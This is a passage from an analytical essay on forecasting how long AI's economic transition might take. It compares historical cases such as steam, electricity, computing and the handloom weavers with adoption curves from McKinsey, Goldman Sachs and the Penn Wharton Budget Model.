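The lists group technologies differently. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the internal combustion engine alongside electricity in the period from 1860 to 1900, while Perez makes the car central to the next revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also include advances in synthetic materials among the defining changes of 1930 to 1950. Perez considers plastics a revolutionary technology but doesn't count them as a separate technological revolution, because they arrived midway through one that had begun with Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913.

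A forecaster who averaged the completed periods in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's list would get

$$\frac{30 + 25 + 40 + 20}{4} \approx 29 \text{ years}$$

Perez's revolutions begin 50 years apart on average, and the two completed revolutions in Schneider and Vipond's list average 95 years. The figure for the same two centuries can be 29, 50 or 95 years, mostly because historians group the events differently.

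*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) counts personal computers, the internet, mobile networks and AI as four revolutions in the last fifty years, where Perez sees one. It also compares AI with nuclear technology because of the risks. Its list of earlier upheavals includes the Black Death of 1347–1351 and the invention of writing, which took centuries to spread.

### AI as part of the computing revolution

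Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes about innovation, once asked Perez whether AI was the start of a sixth revolution. She replied that it continued the revolution in computing and communications. In her 2024 essay, Perez dates that revolution from the microprocessor in the 1970s and describes the internet as its second leap. AI may be the third, since it depends on the internet, which depends on powerful chips.

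Treating AI as part of the computing revolution moves the starting date from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 back to about 1971. As Wladawsky-Berger summarises the theory, each revolution begins with an installation period of 20 to 30 years, when investors fund experiments and usually create a bubble. After a crash, the technology spreads through the whole economy during a deployment period of similar length. If AI began a new revolution in 2022, that revolution would end between 2062 and 2082. If AI instead belongs to a computing revolution that is only now entering deployment, that revolution would end between about 2046 and 2056.

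But computing hasn't followed this schedule. Installation should have ended by about 2001, yet in 2024 Perez still described the revolution as about to enter its golden age. Neither the dot-com crash nor the 2008 financial crisis had brought the change she expected. In 2022, she gave six reasons for the delay. Three concern the nature of the revolution and three its context, chiefly China and a global financial system detached from production. Even if all six are right, installation has lasted about twice as long as expected, so the pattern can't reliably predict when the next stage will begin.

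The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) applies Perez's theory to the boom in data centres. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were expected to spend $750 billion on them over two years. If this boom is the bubble that ends the installation phase, most of AI's economic benefits will come after a crash.

Perez's argument that AI depends on earlier technologies doesn't settle which revolution it belongs to. Electricity depended on cheap steel, which engineers developed during the age of railways, yet Perez puts steel at the centre of a later revolution. She accepts that a new technology may become part of the current revolution or prepare the next, and suggests that AI could help start a sixth one with biotechnology and new materials. Whether to date AI's revolution from 1971 or 2022 may be clear only in retrospect.

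### How selection distorts the answer

A list of only successful technologies leaves out the transitions that never happened. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) mentions commercial hydrogen cars, flying cars and moon bases among the things experts wrongly expected soon. Suppose six technologies transformed an industry in 20, 25, 30, 40, 50 and 60 years, while four equally promising ones never did. The median is 35 years for the six successes but 55 for all ten, because the four failures count as longer than any success.

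Choosing only slow technologies biases a forecast toward slow adoption. The OECD economists based their fast scenario for AI adoption on mobile phones. A forecaster who left out phones because they seemed less important than electricity would miss that scenario.

Choosing famous technologies probably also favours slow ones. Historians study electricity closely because it eventually changed whole factories and cities, and changes that large take a long time. They have written much less about how quickly accountants switched to spreadsheets. A fair sample needs to include some less dramatic changes like this one.

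Forecasters can also easily count one transition several times, because technologies overlap. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list eight general-purpose technologies: steam power, factories, railways, electricity, the internal combustion engine, mass production, computers and the internet. If all eight are independent, the chance that the next transition will be the fastest yet is one in nine. But railways ran on steam, and the internet needed computers. Grouping the eight into Schneider and Vipond's three industrial revolutions leaves only three cases and raises the chance to one in four.

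According to Fisher and Severini, the futurist Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off along an S-curve, but argues that each builds on earlier ones and rises more steeply than they did. If he is right, including older cases in an average makes the predicted transition too slow. But he assumes that the acceleration will continue, which is one of the things a forecaster is trying to find out.

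### The Industrial Revolution as the only precedent

Schneider and Vipond suggest that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for the AI transition. Machines may have displaced workers between 1750 and 1850 on a scale not matched since. Those machines replaced human muscle and dexterity, and developers now want AI to replace human thinking. Early digital technology, by contrast, mostly helped workers instead of replacing them.

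Schneider and Vipond argue that good data can't make up for a comparison on the wrong scale. An economist in 1750 couldn't have predicted the next century's changes, even with excellent recent data and today's statistical methods. Someone who studies only the last fifty years may be just as badly misled about AI.

This is a good reason to study older cases, but matching cases by scale requires knowing how big AI's effects will be. The claim that these effects will rival those of the Industrial Revolution is a forecast, which Schneider and Vipond attribute to technologists.

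Their example also shows a limit of matching by scale. The best match available to the economist of 1750 would have been the farming revolution, which took thousands of years to spread. Using it to predict the length of industrialisation would have given an answer at least ten times too long. If the first Industrial Revolution is the only precedent for AI, then with just one past case, the chance that the AI transition will be faster than that one is one in two.

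Schneider and Vipond are mainly interested in what happens to workers, such as how many lose their jobs and whether the new jobs are worse. Governments can learn to watch for those harms from a single well-documented case, even if it is little help in predicting how quickly the harms will come.

### Arguing from the lack of a precedent

In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4 percent. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that is already in use on a large scale, so their estimate combines a capability timeline with part of a transition. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded:

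$$0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.16 \times 0.6 \times 0.46 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.004$$

The lowest figure, 16 percent, is the chance that running an AGI will cost less than $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work. Other steps include making cheap robots, building enough chip factories and avoiding a war that halts progress.

The estimate would be far too low if early AI greatly sped up the later steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered this unlikely, mainly because they found no precedent for it. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for more steam engines, and computers helped engineers design better chips, but neither led to runaway growth. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, with no jump when design software arrived. Their other examples are electricity, printed books, cars and better crop yields.

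Two of these cases are weaker than they look. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that while steam was spreading in the 1700s, British output per person never grew by more than 1 percent a year. But steam's largest contribution came after 1850, although even that was too small to count as an explosion. Better crop yields, the second case, were part of the population feedback loop that Davidson says helped raise world growth about a hundredfold over several thousand years.

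A more general weakness is that in all six cases people did the inventing, and the technology was a tool that helped them. The proposed acceleration would come from AI taking over that work, which no earlier technology could do, so the six cases can't show what happens when a machine replaces human inventors.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also had reasons that don't depend on precedent. They expected early AGI to be expensive and unreliable, companies to need years to learn how to use it, and physical limits to slow the construction of chip factories and power stations. But they accepted that cheap, superhuman AGI could speed up its own development. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of AGI forecasts, remarks that even 2043 now feels late for AGI. That is evidence against pessimism about capability, but it doesn't show that AI will be doing nearly all work by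 2043.

### Choosing cases fairly

Forecasters can avoid some of these errors by setting a rule for which technologies to include before they look up any durations. The rule might include every technology that reached a tenth of American firms after 1880, plus those that investors backed heavily but that never reached that share. It should also state when two technologies count as one case. The rule may still be poor, but nobody can adjust it afterwards to get a preferred number.

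Matching cases by the cause of delay also helps, because forecasters can often identify that cause in advance, unlike the scale of the eventual effects. An AI system that replaces call-centre staff resembles AT&T's automatic switch, because telephone operators also did many jobs besides connecting calls. A robot that needs a new factory layout resembles the electric motor. For an AI feature in an office's existing word processor, earlier software updates are a better guide than either. A forecaster may therefore need a different class of past cases for each use of AI.

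When several classes remain plausible, the forecaster should report a result for each. Suppose the general-purpose technology class gives a median of 30 years and the new-worker class gives 5. Averaging them gives 17.5 years, a length that neither class supports. It is more useful to ask each class for the chance that the transition will be over in ten years. If the answers are 10 percent and 80 percent, and the two classes seem equally apt, the combined chance is

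$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 80\% = 45\%$$

The equal weights are a judgement that historical evidence can't settle. But because the figures are listed separately, a reader who expects AI to work out its own useful applications soon can give more weight to the 80 percent figure.

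## Where a 25-year estimate comes from and how far to trust it

Twenty-five years falls inside the range that most of these comparisons suggest, which is probably why it sounds reasonable as a forecast for AI. But nobody appears to have published a derivation of it.

The clearest explicit use of a 25-year estimate is by Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2025 as *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*. Nadella said that economic growth from the Industrial Revolution appeared only after about 70 years of diffusion, and that what took 70 or perhaps 150 years then "may happen in 20 years, 25 years". He expects a delay because companies have to change how they work, but he didn't explain why it would last 20 or 25 years. His figures imply a speed-up of between 2.8 times (from 70 years to 25) and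 7.5 times (from 150 years to 20). One of his interviewers had suggested that each revolution spreads faster than the last, but not by how much. Nadella added that he would love to see 200 years of industrial change compressed into 20, "if we're lucky", so his remark is closer to a hope than a forecast.

Twenty-five years also appears as a survey horizon in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which asked economists about 2030 and 2050. On average, they gave a 14 percent probability to AI advancing rapidly by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expects the American economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year instead of 2.5, which would make it a quarter larger by 2050 than it would otherwise be. The survey's organisers chose 2050, and the economists weren't predicting that the transition would end then.

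### Four routes to 25

Any account of where the 25-year estimate comes from is therefore a reconstruction. At least four lines of reasoning lead to 25 years or close to it.

| Route | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Microprocessor, 1971 | American productivity growth picks up, about 1995 | 24 |
| Perez's installation period | A technological revolution begins | Investors' boom ends in a crash | 20–30 |
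| McKinsey's adoption range | A technology goes on sale | It reaches full adoption | 8–28 |
| One generation | New workers start learning the technology | They make up most of the workforce | 20–30 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates have very different end points. The 24 years for computing end when the productivity boom begins, while Perez's 20 to 30 years cover only the first half of a technological revolution. McKinsey's 2017 report *A Future That Works* gives a range with a midpoint of 18 years, and 25 is near the slow end.

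The generational route has two versions. The economic historian Brad DeLong, in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air*, estimates that since 1870 about a fifth of the world economy has multiplied its productivity by five every thirty years, while the other four fifths have improved by about 25 percent. Average productivity therefore doubles in a generation:

$$0.2 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 1.25 = 2$$

Before 1870, leading industries took about 100 years to make the same fivefold gain. DeLong illustrates the later pattern with the economies of 1870, 1903, 1936, 1969 and 2002, spaced exactly 33 years apart. Economic change is unlikely to be that regular, so the generation looks more like a convenient way to divide history than a duration he measured. One reader objected that the last thirty years don't fit the pattern well, since computing improved by far more than 5 percent a year while transport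 hardly improved at all. If DeLong is right, transforming a fifth of the economy takes thirty years. A technology that affected most kinds of work at once could take more or less time.

The other version concerns retirement. Suppose careers last 43 years and workers are spread evenly across them. Twenty-five years after a technology arrives, the share of workers who started their careers with it is

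$$\frac{25}{43} \approx 58\%$$

This mechanism is real, but it sets the pace only if older workers can't learn the new methods and employers still need those workers. AT&T didn't have to wait for its operators to retire before installing automatic switches.

Someone looking for evidence of a 25-year transition will find it in these figures, but could find nearly as much for 15 years, which is within McKinsey's range, or for 40, which is about how long electricity took.

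### One set of dates, two forecasts

A more careful forecaster might start from the three usual cases: 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 24 for computing.

The start and end dates are defensible but aren't consistent across technologies. Steam's period runs from Watt's patent in 1769 to about 1850, and electricity's from Edison's power station in 1882 to the early 1920s. Crawford, in Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow*, instead counts about fifty years from the invention of electric motors to the transformation of factories. The newsletter TheWhiteBox's *Why history won't be kind to AI* counts 38 years for electricity, ending in 1920, when it overtook steam as a source of horsepower. Computing's 24 years start with a component, the microprocessor, although businesses had been using mainframe computers since the 1950s.

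Even if everyone accepts these lengths, they support two very different forecasts.

The first treats the three lengths as draws from one distribution, so AI is simply a fourth draw and the order doesn't matter. Durations can't be negative and tend to differ by multiples, so it makes sense to work with their logarithms. The central estimate is then the geometric mean:

$$\sqrt[3]{80 \times 40 \times 24} \approx 42.5 \text{ years}$$

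For a range that should contain the next case 80 percent of the time, the formula is

$$\exp\left(m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}\right)$$

Here *m* is the average of the logarithms, 3.75, and *s* is their standard deviation, 0.604. The number of cases, *n*, is 3. The multiplier *t* comes from the t-distribution, which widens the range to allow for having estimated the spread from so few cases. With three cases it is 1.886, so the range is

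$$\exp(3.75 \pm 1.32) \approx 11 \text{ to } 160 \text{ years}$$

Three cases can't narrow it much further, and the calculation assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful because computers run on electricity.

The second forecast treats the lengths as a shortening series. From steam to computing, the length fell to 24/80, or 30 percent, of what it had been. That took two steps, so the average step multiplied it by the square root of 0.3, about 0.55. One more step gives

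$$24 \times \sqrt{\frac{24}{80}} \approx 13 \text{ years}$$

The estimate assumes that transitions really are getting shorter, that they will keep shortening at the same rate, and that AI is a new transition rather than a late stage of computing. The length of the electricity transition drops out of the calculation, so the estimate is the same whether it was 40 years or Crawford's 50.

The three cases can't show which forecast is better. Three unrelated numbers fall in descending order one time in six, so the order alone is weak evidence of a trend. The shrinking lags in larger samples don't show which forecast is better either, because they mostly concern when technologies arrive.

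Neither method gives 25. It is well below the first estimate and nearly twice the second.

### Moving the dates

Changing a single date can alter both forecasts substantially. Each row of the table after the first shows both forecasts recalculated with the dates changed as described. All lengths are in years.

| Dates used | Steam, electricity, computing | Geometric mean | 80 percent range | Next in a shortening series |
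|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 80, 40, 24 | 43 | 11–160 | 13 |
| Computing starts with business mainframes, about 1958 | 80, 40, 37 | 49 | 19–124 | 25 |
| Steam starts with Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 138, 40, 24 | 51 | 7–360 | 10 |
| Steam runs from profitable high pressure in textile mills to the middle of its peak, 1840–1860 | 20, 40, 24 | 27 | 12–59 | 26 |
| All three end when the main productivity surge ends | 101, 47, 34 | 54 | 16–184 | 20 |

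The last row ends steam's clock in 1870, electricity's in 1929 and computing's in about 2005.

Two of these choices do produce about 25 years. The first counts the computer transition from mainframes and assumes that transitions keep getting shorter. The second counts the steam transition from so late a date that successive transitions no longer get shorter. It also changes only steam's dates, though a forecaster who wants to start with a mature product would have to find the equivalent date for electricity and computing too.

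The 80 percent ranges don't include this uncertainty about dates. They describe how much the next case might differ from the earlier ones if everyone agreed on how to measure them. A range that also included the uncertainty about dates would be wider than 11 to 160 years.

### A scenario, not a bound

Computing took 24 years by the same dates that make 25 seem natural, and steam and electricity took longer than 25, so 25 years is neither a minimum nor a maximum for a transition. If AI is another draw from the same distribution, the first calculation gives it about a 26 percent chance of taking less than 25 years and about a 9 percent chance of taking less than ten.

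Twenty-five years can still be useful as a scenario, which only has to be plausible and worth preparing for. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts this way, to structure planning rather than to supply a single date to optimise around. The same advice suits forecasts of economic change. For example, a pension fund could test its finances against transitions of 10, 25 and 45 years without deciding which is most likely.

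The 25-year scenario needs a defined start and end. One version might start with ChatGPT's release in 2022 and end in 2047, when AI has clearly raised national productivity. Another might start when AI can do a particular job and end when most firms use it for that job. Both are 25-year transitions, but they would have quite different consequences for the fund. When Crawford guessed that the transition would take decades, a reader of Roots of Progress replied that it would help to say what counts as the end.

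Planners also need to decide in advance what would make them abandon a scenario. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines once AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or once it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Because these triggers concern what AI can do, someone planning for a 25-year transition would also need triggers based on how it is used, such as the share of firms that have reorganised a whole department around AI.

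### Adoption periods in economic projections

Economic projections usually bring in history through an adoption curve, which sets how much of AI's eventual effect arrives each year.

McKinsey's 2017 report estimated when machines would be able to do each kind of work and when that would be cheaper than paying people, then applied its range of 8 to 28 years. It concluded that half of the work people did at the time could be automated by 2055, give or take 20 years. In 2023, McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* moved the midpoint to 2045, within a range of 2030 to 2060. The midpoint was then 22 years away, compared with 38 in the 2017 report.

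McKinsey moved the date mainly because generative AI had increased what machines could do, not because adoption had turned out faster than in the past. The forecast combined a capability timeline with an adoption period, and the capability timeline was wrong. A forecaster who took "2055" from the first report as evidence of slow diffusion would have misread it.

McKinsey still compares AI with earlier technologies. Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Agents, robots, and us* that existing technologies, including some demonstrated only in laboratories, could in theory automate 57 percent of American work hours, but they warn that adoption may take decades. Electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and industrial robots took decades. In 2023 only about one in five companies ran most of their applications in the cloud, although cloud computing had been widely available since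 the mid-2000s.

If existing technology could already do more than half of the work in 2025, McKinsey's midpoint of 2045 leaves about 20 years for adoption. The comparison is rough because the two studies don't cover the same work, but it isolates the length of the transition better than the original forecasts do.

Goldman Sachs' economists used history more loosely. In March 2023 they projected that generative AI could raise American labour productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years after businesses had widely adopted it. Their precedents were the electric motor and the personal computer, whose productivity booms they said began about 20 years after the breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses were using the technology. The middle of a ten-year boom that begins in year 20 is year 25, which matches the 25-year estimate. Later in 2023, Goldman's forecasters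 expected AI to start measurably affecting American GDP in 2027, only five years after ChatGPT's release. A measurable effect is a much lower threshold than a boom, so the two dates don't conflict.

The OECD's economists have revised their figures too. Their 2024 projection, *Miracle or Myth?*, assumed that AI adoption would reach between 23 and 40 percent in ten years, based partly on earlier technologies. It estimated that AI would add 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. By 2025, their fastest scenario assumed adoption of about 60 percent, and the productivity range had widened to 0.4 to 1.3 points.

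The most explicit recent use of a historical curve is by Alexander Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. He multiplies three things:

$$\text{productivity gain} = \text{share of GDP affected} \times \text{cost saving} \times \text{adoption so far}$$

Arnon estimates that AI could do work that accounts for 40 percent of American labour income, but that only 23 percent of this will be worth automating. That leaves just under 10 percent of GDP, a share he expects to grow to about 15 percent. He expects labour cost savings on this work to rise from 25 to 40 percent.

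For the adoption curve, he combines four earlier technologies, starting each clock with its first big mass-market product:

- personal computers, with the IBM PC in 1981
- the internet, with the Netscape browser in 1995
- cloud computing, with Amazon's S3 storage service in 2006
- smartphones, with the iPhone in 2007

Arnon counts AI adoption from the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In the earlier cases, 40 to 50 percent of workers were using the technology after a decade, and adoption then slowed sharply. Arnon extends the combined curve to 35 years and concludes that firms will have almost fully absorbed generative AI by about 2040, 18 years after ChatGPT's release.

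Little data supports the later part of that curve. In 2025 the iPhone was only 18 years old and Netscape's browser was 30, so beyond year 30 the curve can be based only on the personal computer and extrapolation.

Yee and colleagues use cloud computing as an example of slow adoption, but Arnon includes it in a fairly fast curve. They use different end points. Arnon counts everyone who works for a firm that uses the cloud in its production, while Yee and colleagues count only companies that run most of their applications on the cloud.

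In Arnon's projection, AI's contribution to productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. AI makes productivity 1.5 percent higher than it would otherwise be by 2035, nearly 3 percent higher by 2055 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. Adoption is nearly complete after 18 years, but only about four fifths of the productivity gain expected by 2075 has arrived by 2055, after 33 years. A 25-year estimate is therefore longer than adoption takes, but too short for the full productivity gain to arrive.

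The adoption curve mostly determines when the gains arrive, and the other two terms determine how large they are. Suppose AI will eventually raise productivity by 3 percent. If that takes 30 years, it adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and if it takes 15, about 0.2. Either way the economy ends up the same size. An error in the adoption period therefore has a limited effect on a long-run forecast like Arnon's, though it could badly mislead a government planning for the next ten years. His estimate of the eventual gain is more open to error, because it leaves out new products and any effect of AI on the pace of invention.

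### Is it safer to assume decades?

Hanson expects today's AI to take decades to have a big effect, although he also extrapolated from farming and industry to an economy that doubles in weeks. He argues for the slower timeline in the Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. He was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and now thinks he gullibly believed the hype of the time. During the dot-com boom, enthusiasts again said the old rules no longer applied. Economists who had studied earlier technologies expected the internet to take much longer to have a big effect, and Hanson thinks they were basically right.

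Hanson isn't following the technical details of AI closely and says he doesn't need to. A general-purpose technology's future uses are hard to predict in detail, so he prefers to rely on a pattern that has held repeatedly. His end point is an effect large enough to notice in GDP growth or in the share of people who work.

This is a good defence of starting from history. Everyone can see the assumption, and a forecaster who has to explain why AI will be faster than electricity is less likely to be swayed by an impressive demonstration. Hanson quotes one such explanation from Andrew McAfee, an MIT researcher, who expects generative AI to have its effects sooner because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that creating economic value takes much more than that, and many firms have found it hard. McAfee's reasons explain why people can start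 using AI quickly, but not why firms would reorganise quickly.

A fixed period is transparent only if its user states the dates and cases behind it. Arnon states both, so anyone can replace his curve with another. Nadella's 25 years can't be checked in the same way, and "decades" alone is hardly better.

It also guards only against estimates that are too short. A forecaster who ignores the details of every new technology will be right about most of them but will miss any that really is different. McKinsey's 2017 dates were cautious and, by the company's own reckoning, about ten years too late. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task also moved 13 years closer between two surveys held a year apart. These revisions show that a long estimate can be as wrong as a short one, but they mainly concern capability, so they don't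 refute Hanson's claim about diffusion.

Hanson's rule also depends on AI remaining a tool that people have to fit into their work. He accepts that transformative AI will probably come eventually, but his prediction of decades applies to the kind of AI that firms were struggling to use when he wrote. One of his readers suggested that AI might someday be smart enough to reorganise some of the work itself, but thought this was a long way off. If that happened, the past would be a much poorer guide, because in every earlier case people had to redesign the work.

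Productivity statistics are unlikely to show early on that the 25-year assumption is wrong. Arnon expects AI to add 0.09 percentage points to productivity growth in 2027. If the true figure were three times as large, growth would be only 0.18 points higher, and it often varies by more than that from one year to the next. A forecaster would learn more from watching how firms use AI and whether they have started to reorganise around it.

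## How change is spread over the years of a transition

Two occupations can both take 25 years to disappear, with one losing a few percent of its jobs every year and the other losing most of them within five years. Workers and governments would experience these transitions very differently, even though they are the same length.

### The fastest year

If adoption follows a logistic curve, the share of users *s* grows each year by

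$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,s\,(1-s)$$

Growth is fastest when *s* is one half, which makes the peak *k*/4. The 10–90 duration *D* equals 4.39/*k*, so

$$\text{peak yearly change} = \frac{k}{4} = \frac{4.39}{4D} \approx \frac{1.1}{D}$$

The table compares this peak with an even spread, in which use rises from 10 to 90 percent by the same amount every year.

| 10–90 duration | Peak on a logistic curve | Even spread |
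|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 11 points a year | 8 points a year |
| 25 years | 4.4 points a year | 3.2 points a year |
| 40 years | 2.7 points a year | 2 points a year |

The peak pace of adoption is only about a third higher than an even pace would be, but it is 25 times the pace when 1 percent of users have adopted. At that early stage of a 25-year transition, use is growing by less than 0.2 percentage points a year, so anyone who projects that pace forward will badly underestimate later growth.

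If jobs disappear in proportion to the work that machines take over, a shrinking occupation loses a fraction *ks* of its remaining workers each year. This fraction keeps rising until the end of the transition, so the workers who stay longest face the highest rate of job loss. In a 25-year transition, the rate is about 9 percent a year at the midpoint and approaches 18 percent by the end. If careers last 43 years, retirement removes only about 2.3 percent of workers a year. Even in a 25-year transition, jobs disappear faster than workers retire once machines do about 13 percent of the work.

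### Many curves added together

Sectors of an economy start to change at different times, so national figures can make a transition look slower than it is for workers in each sector. For example, an economy might have ten sectors of equal size, each taking ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its transition and reaching its midpoint three years after the one before. The whole economy would then take about 25 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, and would never change by more than 3.3 percentage points a year, while each sector would peak at 11 points a year.

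Wages are one reason the starting dates differ. Ulster manufacturers still wove linen by hand in the 1840s, although the power looms that had taken over British cotton weaving needed only minor changes to weave it. The economic historian Robert Allen explains in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2017) that Irish labour was too cheap for power looms to be profitable. After the Famine reduced the workforce and wages rose, power weaving began to spread in the 1850s, about half a century after it had become commercially viable in England.

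One sector's transition can also start another's. When spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, demand for weavers soared and their pay rose. From 1793 to 1817 they earned nearly twice what they would have if their pay had only kept pace with building labourers'. This made even a slow power loom worth using. Allen calculates that without the higher pay, a loom would have needed to run about twice as fast to compete with hand weaving, a speed engineers didn't reach until around 1820.

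### The handloom weavers

Britain's cotton industry switched from hand weaving to the power loom with a 10–90 duration of about 21 years, from 1820 to about 1841, based on interpolating between Allen's estimates. For that duration, the formula predicts peak growth of 5.2 percentage points a year in the power loom's share of cloth, which grew by about 5.3 points a year between 1832 and 1835.

The weavers' earnings followed a very different path. The table combines Allen's estimates with figures for family earnings near the Lancashire town of Colne from *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024).

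| Year | Cotton cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Family's weekly earnings near Colne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 52 shillings (1814) |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 23 shillings |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 12 shillings |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | – |

Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that weavers' earnings near two Lancashire towns more than halved between 1814 and 1817. Near Colne, a family's earnings fell by about half over five years, from 52 shillings a week in 1814 to 25 in 1819. Near Oldham, a single weaver's wage partly recovered after 1817, so it fell only from 13.75 shillings to 10 over the same five years. These figures aren't adjusted for inflation, and prices peaked around 1815, so the loss of purchasing power was probably somewhat smaller.

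The power loom can't fully explain such an early collapse in weavers' pay, because it still wove only a tenth of the cloth in 1820. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, and the number of weavers kept rising even as their pay fell. The historian E. H. Hunt, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thinks mechanisation did most to force wages down after 1820. Manufacturers paid weavers by the piece, so when cloth became cheaper, pay could fall for everyone who still wove by hand.

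Handloom weavers stayed in the trade because they had few alternatives. In 1820 cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, and owners preferred women and children, who cost less. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence for factory discipline. Someone tracking only the number of handloom weavers would therefore have seen almost no change until the 1830s, by which time a family near Colne had lost more than three quarters of its income.

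Americans left farming much more gradually. According to Vickers and Ziebarth, the share of Americans living in towns and cities rose from about 16 percent in 1860 to nearly 40 percent in 1900, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. This only roughly measures the move off the farm, since immigrants also settled in cities. Vickers and Ziebarth find little sign that machines caused unemployment in those decades, partly because new factory jobs attracted people away from farms while machinery was replacing farm labor. Farming also consists of many tasks, with reapers and tractors taking over different ones decades apart, whereas the power loom replaced the central task of a whole occupation.

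### Engels' pause

Some economists believe most British workers waited decades to benefit from industrialisation. *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1844. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

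Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, so the return on capital rose from about 10 percent to over 20. Owners reinvested much of their profit, and by mid-century there was enough capital for wages to grow along with output. If he is right, the pause was part of the transition. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

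The size of the pause is also in dispute. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, recalculates the rise in output per worker as 39 percent instead of 46, and points out that Allen's price index gives wage growth of 18 percent instead of 12. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate much higher wage growth, at 35 percent, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5 percent. On Clark's figures there was no pause, though neither Allen nor Crafts finds them convincing.

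Crafts also disagrees with Allen about who gained. Allen finds that workers' share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth. Crafts finds that it rose slightly, from 56 percent in 1800 to 60 percent in 1860, while profits grew at the expense of land rents. The findings differ because cotton cloth and other manufactures were getting cheaper faster than the things workers bought, such as bread. Wages kept up with output when measured against the price of the goods employers sold, but lagged behind it when measured against the price of what workers bought.

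Crafts argues that the main problem was slow productivity growth, less than 0.4 percent a year before 1830, while population growth sped up. I find this account more persuasive for the early decades, because steam contributed so little before 1830. But in both accounts, living standards lagged behind output for much of the period. A forecaster who counts the transition as over when output rises will therefore estimate a shorter transition than one who waits for wages to follow.

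Average wages also don't show how far occupations diverged. Around 1770, building labourers and handloom weavers in Lancashire earned similar amounts. Allen finds that by the mid-nineteenth century the labourers earned three to four times as much as the weavers.

### A sudden gain and a gradual one

Esposito and Zhang use a simulation to isolate the effect of speed. In their model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing power and human checking together cost less than a worker. Cheaper production lets firms sell more, and AI makes it easier to start new products, which eventually need staff. But existing products take time to win more customers, so each year their sales close roughly a fifth of the gap to the level that the lower costs would support.

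Esposito and Zhang then make AI's use of computing power 50 percent more efficient and reduce the effort of starting a project by a quarter. If the efficiency gain arrives all at once, hired hours immediately fall by 4.6 percent and real wages by 9.2 percent, and hours recover after about three years. If the same gain spreads over seven years, hours fall by at most 0.23 percent and wages by 0.1 percent, and hours recover after nearly seven years. After fifteen years, hours are 0.3 percent above their starting level in both cases.

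The difference comes from how quickly sales can expand. After a sudden productivity gain, firms need fewer hours of work for the same output right away, but their sales take time to grow. When the gain is gradual, sales can grow as the hours needed for each unit of output fall. If sales of existing products could expand instantly, even a sudden gain would cut hours worked by only 0.07 percent.

I wouldn't use the 4.6 percent as a forecast, because Esposito and Zhang chose the size of the gain for the experiment, and AI improves once in the model and then stops. Wages also adjust freely, which rules out the unemployment that might follow if employers couldn't cut pay. If rising incomes lead people to choose more leisure than the main version assumes, hours are still about 0.5 percent below their starting level after fifteen years. Because the model has only one kind of worker, it can't show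 a group like the weavers losing its livelihood while the average barely moves.

American payrolls showed no sudden drop through early 2026, which within the model rules out a sudden gain of this size. Payroll data can't distinguish a gradual effect of AI from no effect, because a gradual gain would cause a dip of only a quarter of a percent, which is too small to detect.

### Why losses show up before new jobs

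Part of the delay in job creation is real. A company with a support team can use AI to answer customers' questions as soon as the system works well enough. An entrepreneur with an idea for a new product has to build it, test it and find buyers, and may work alone for years before hiring anyone.

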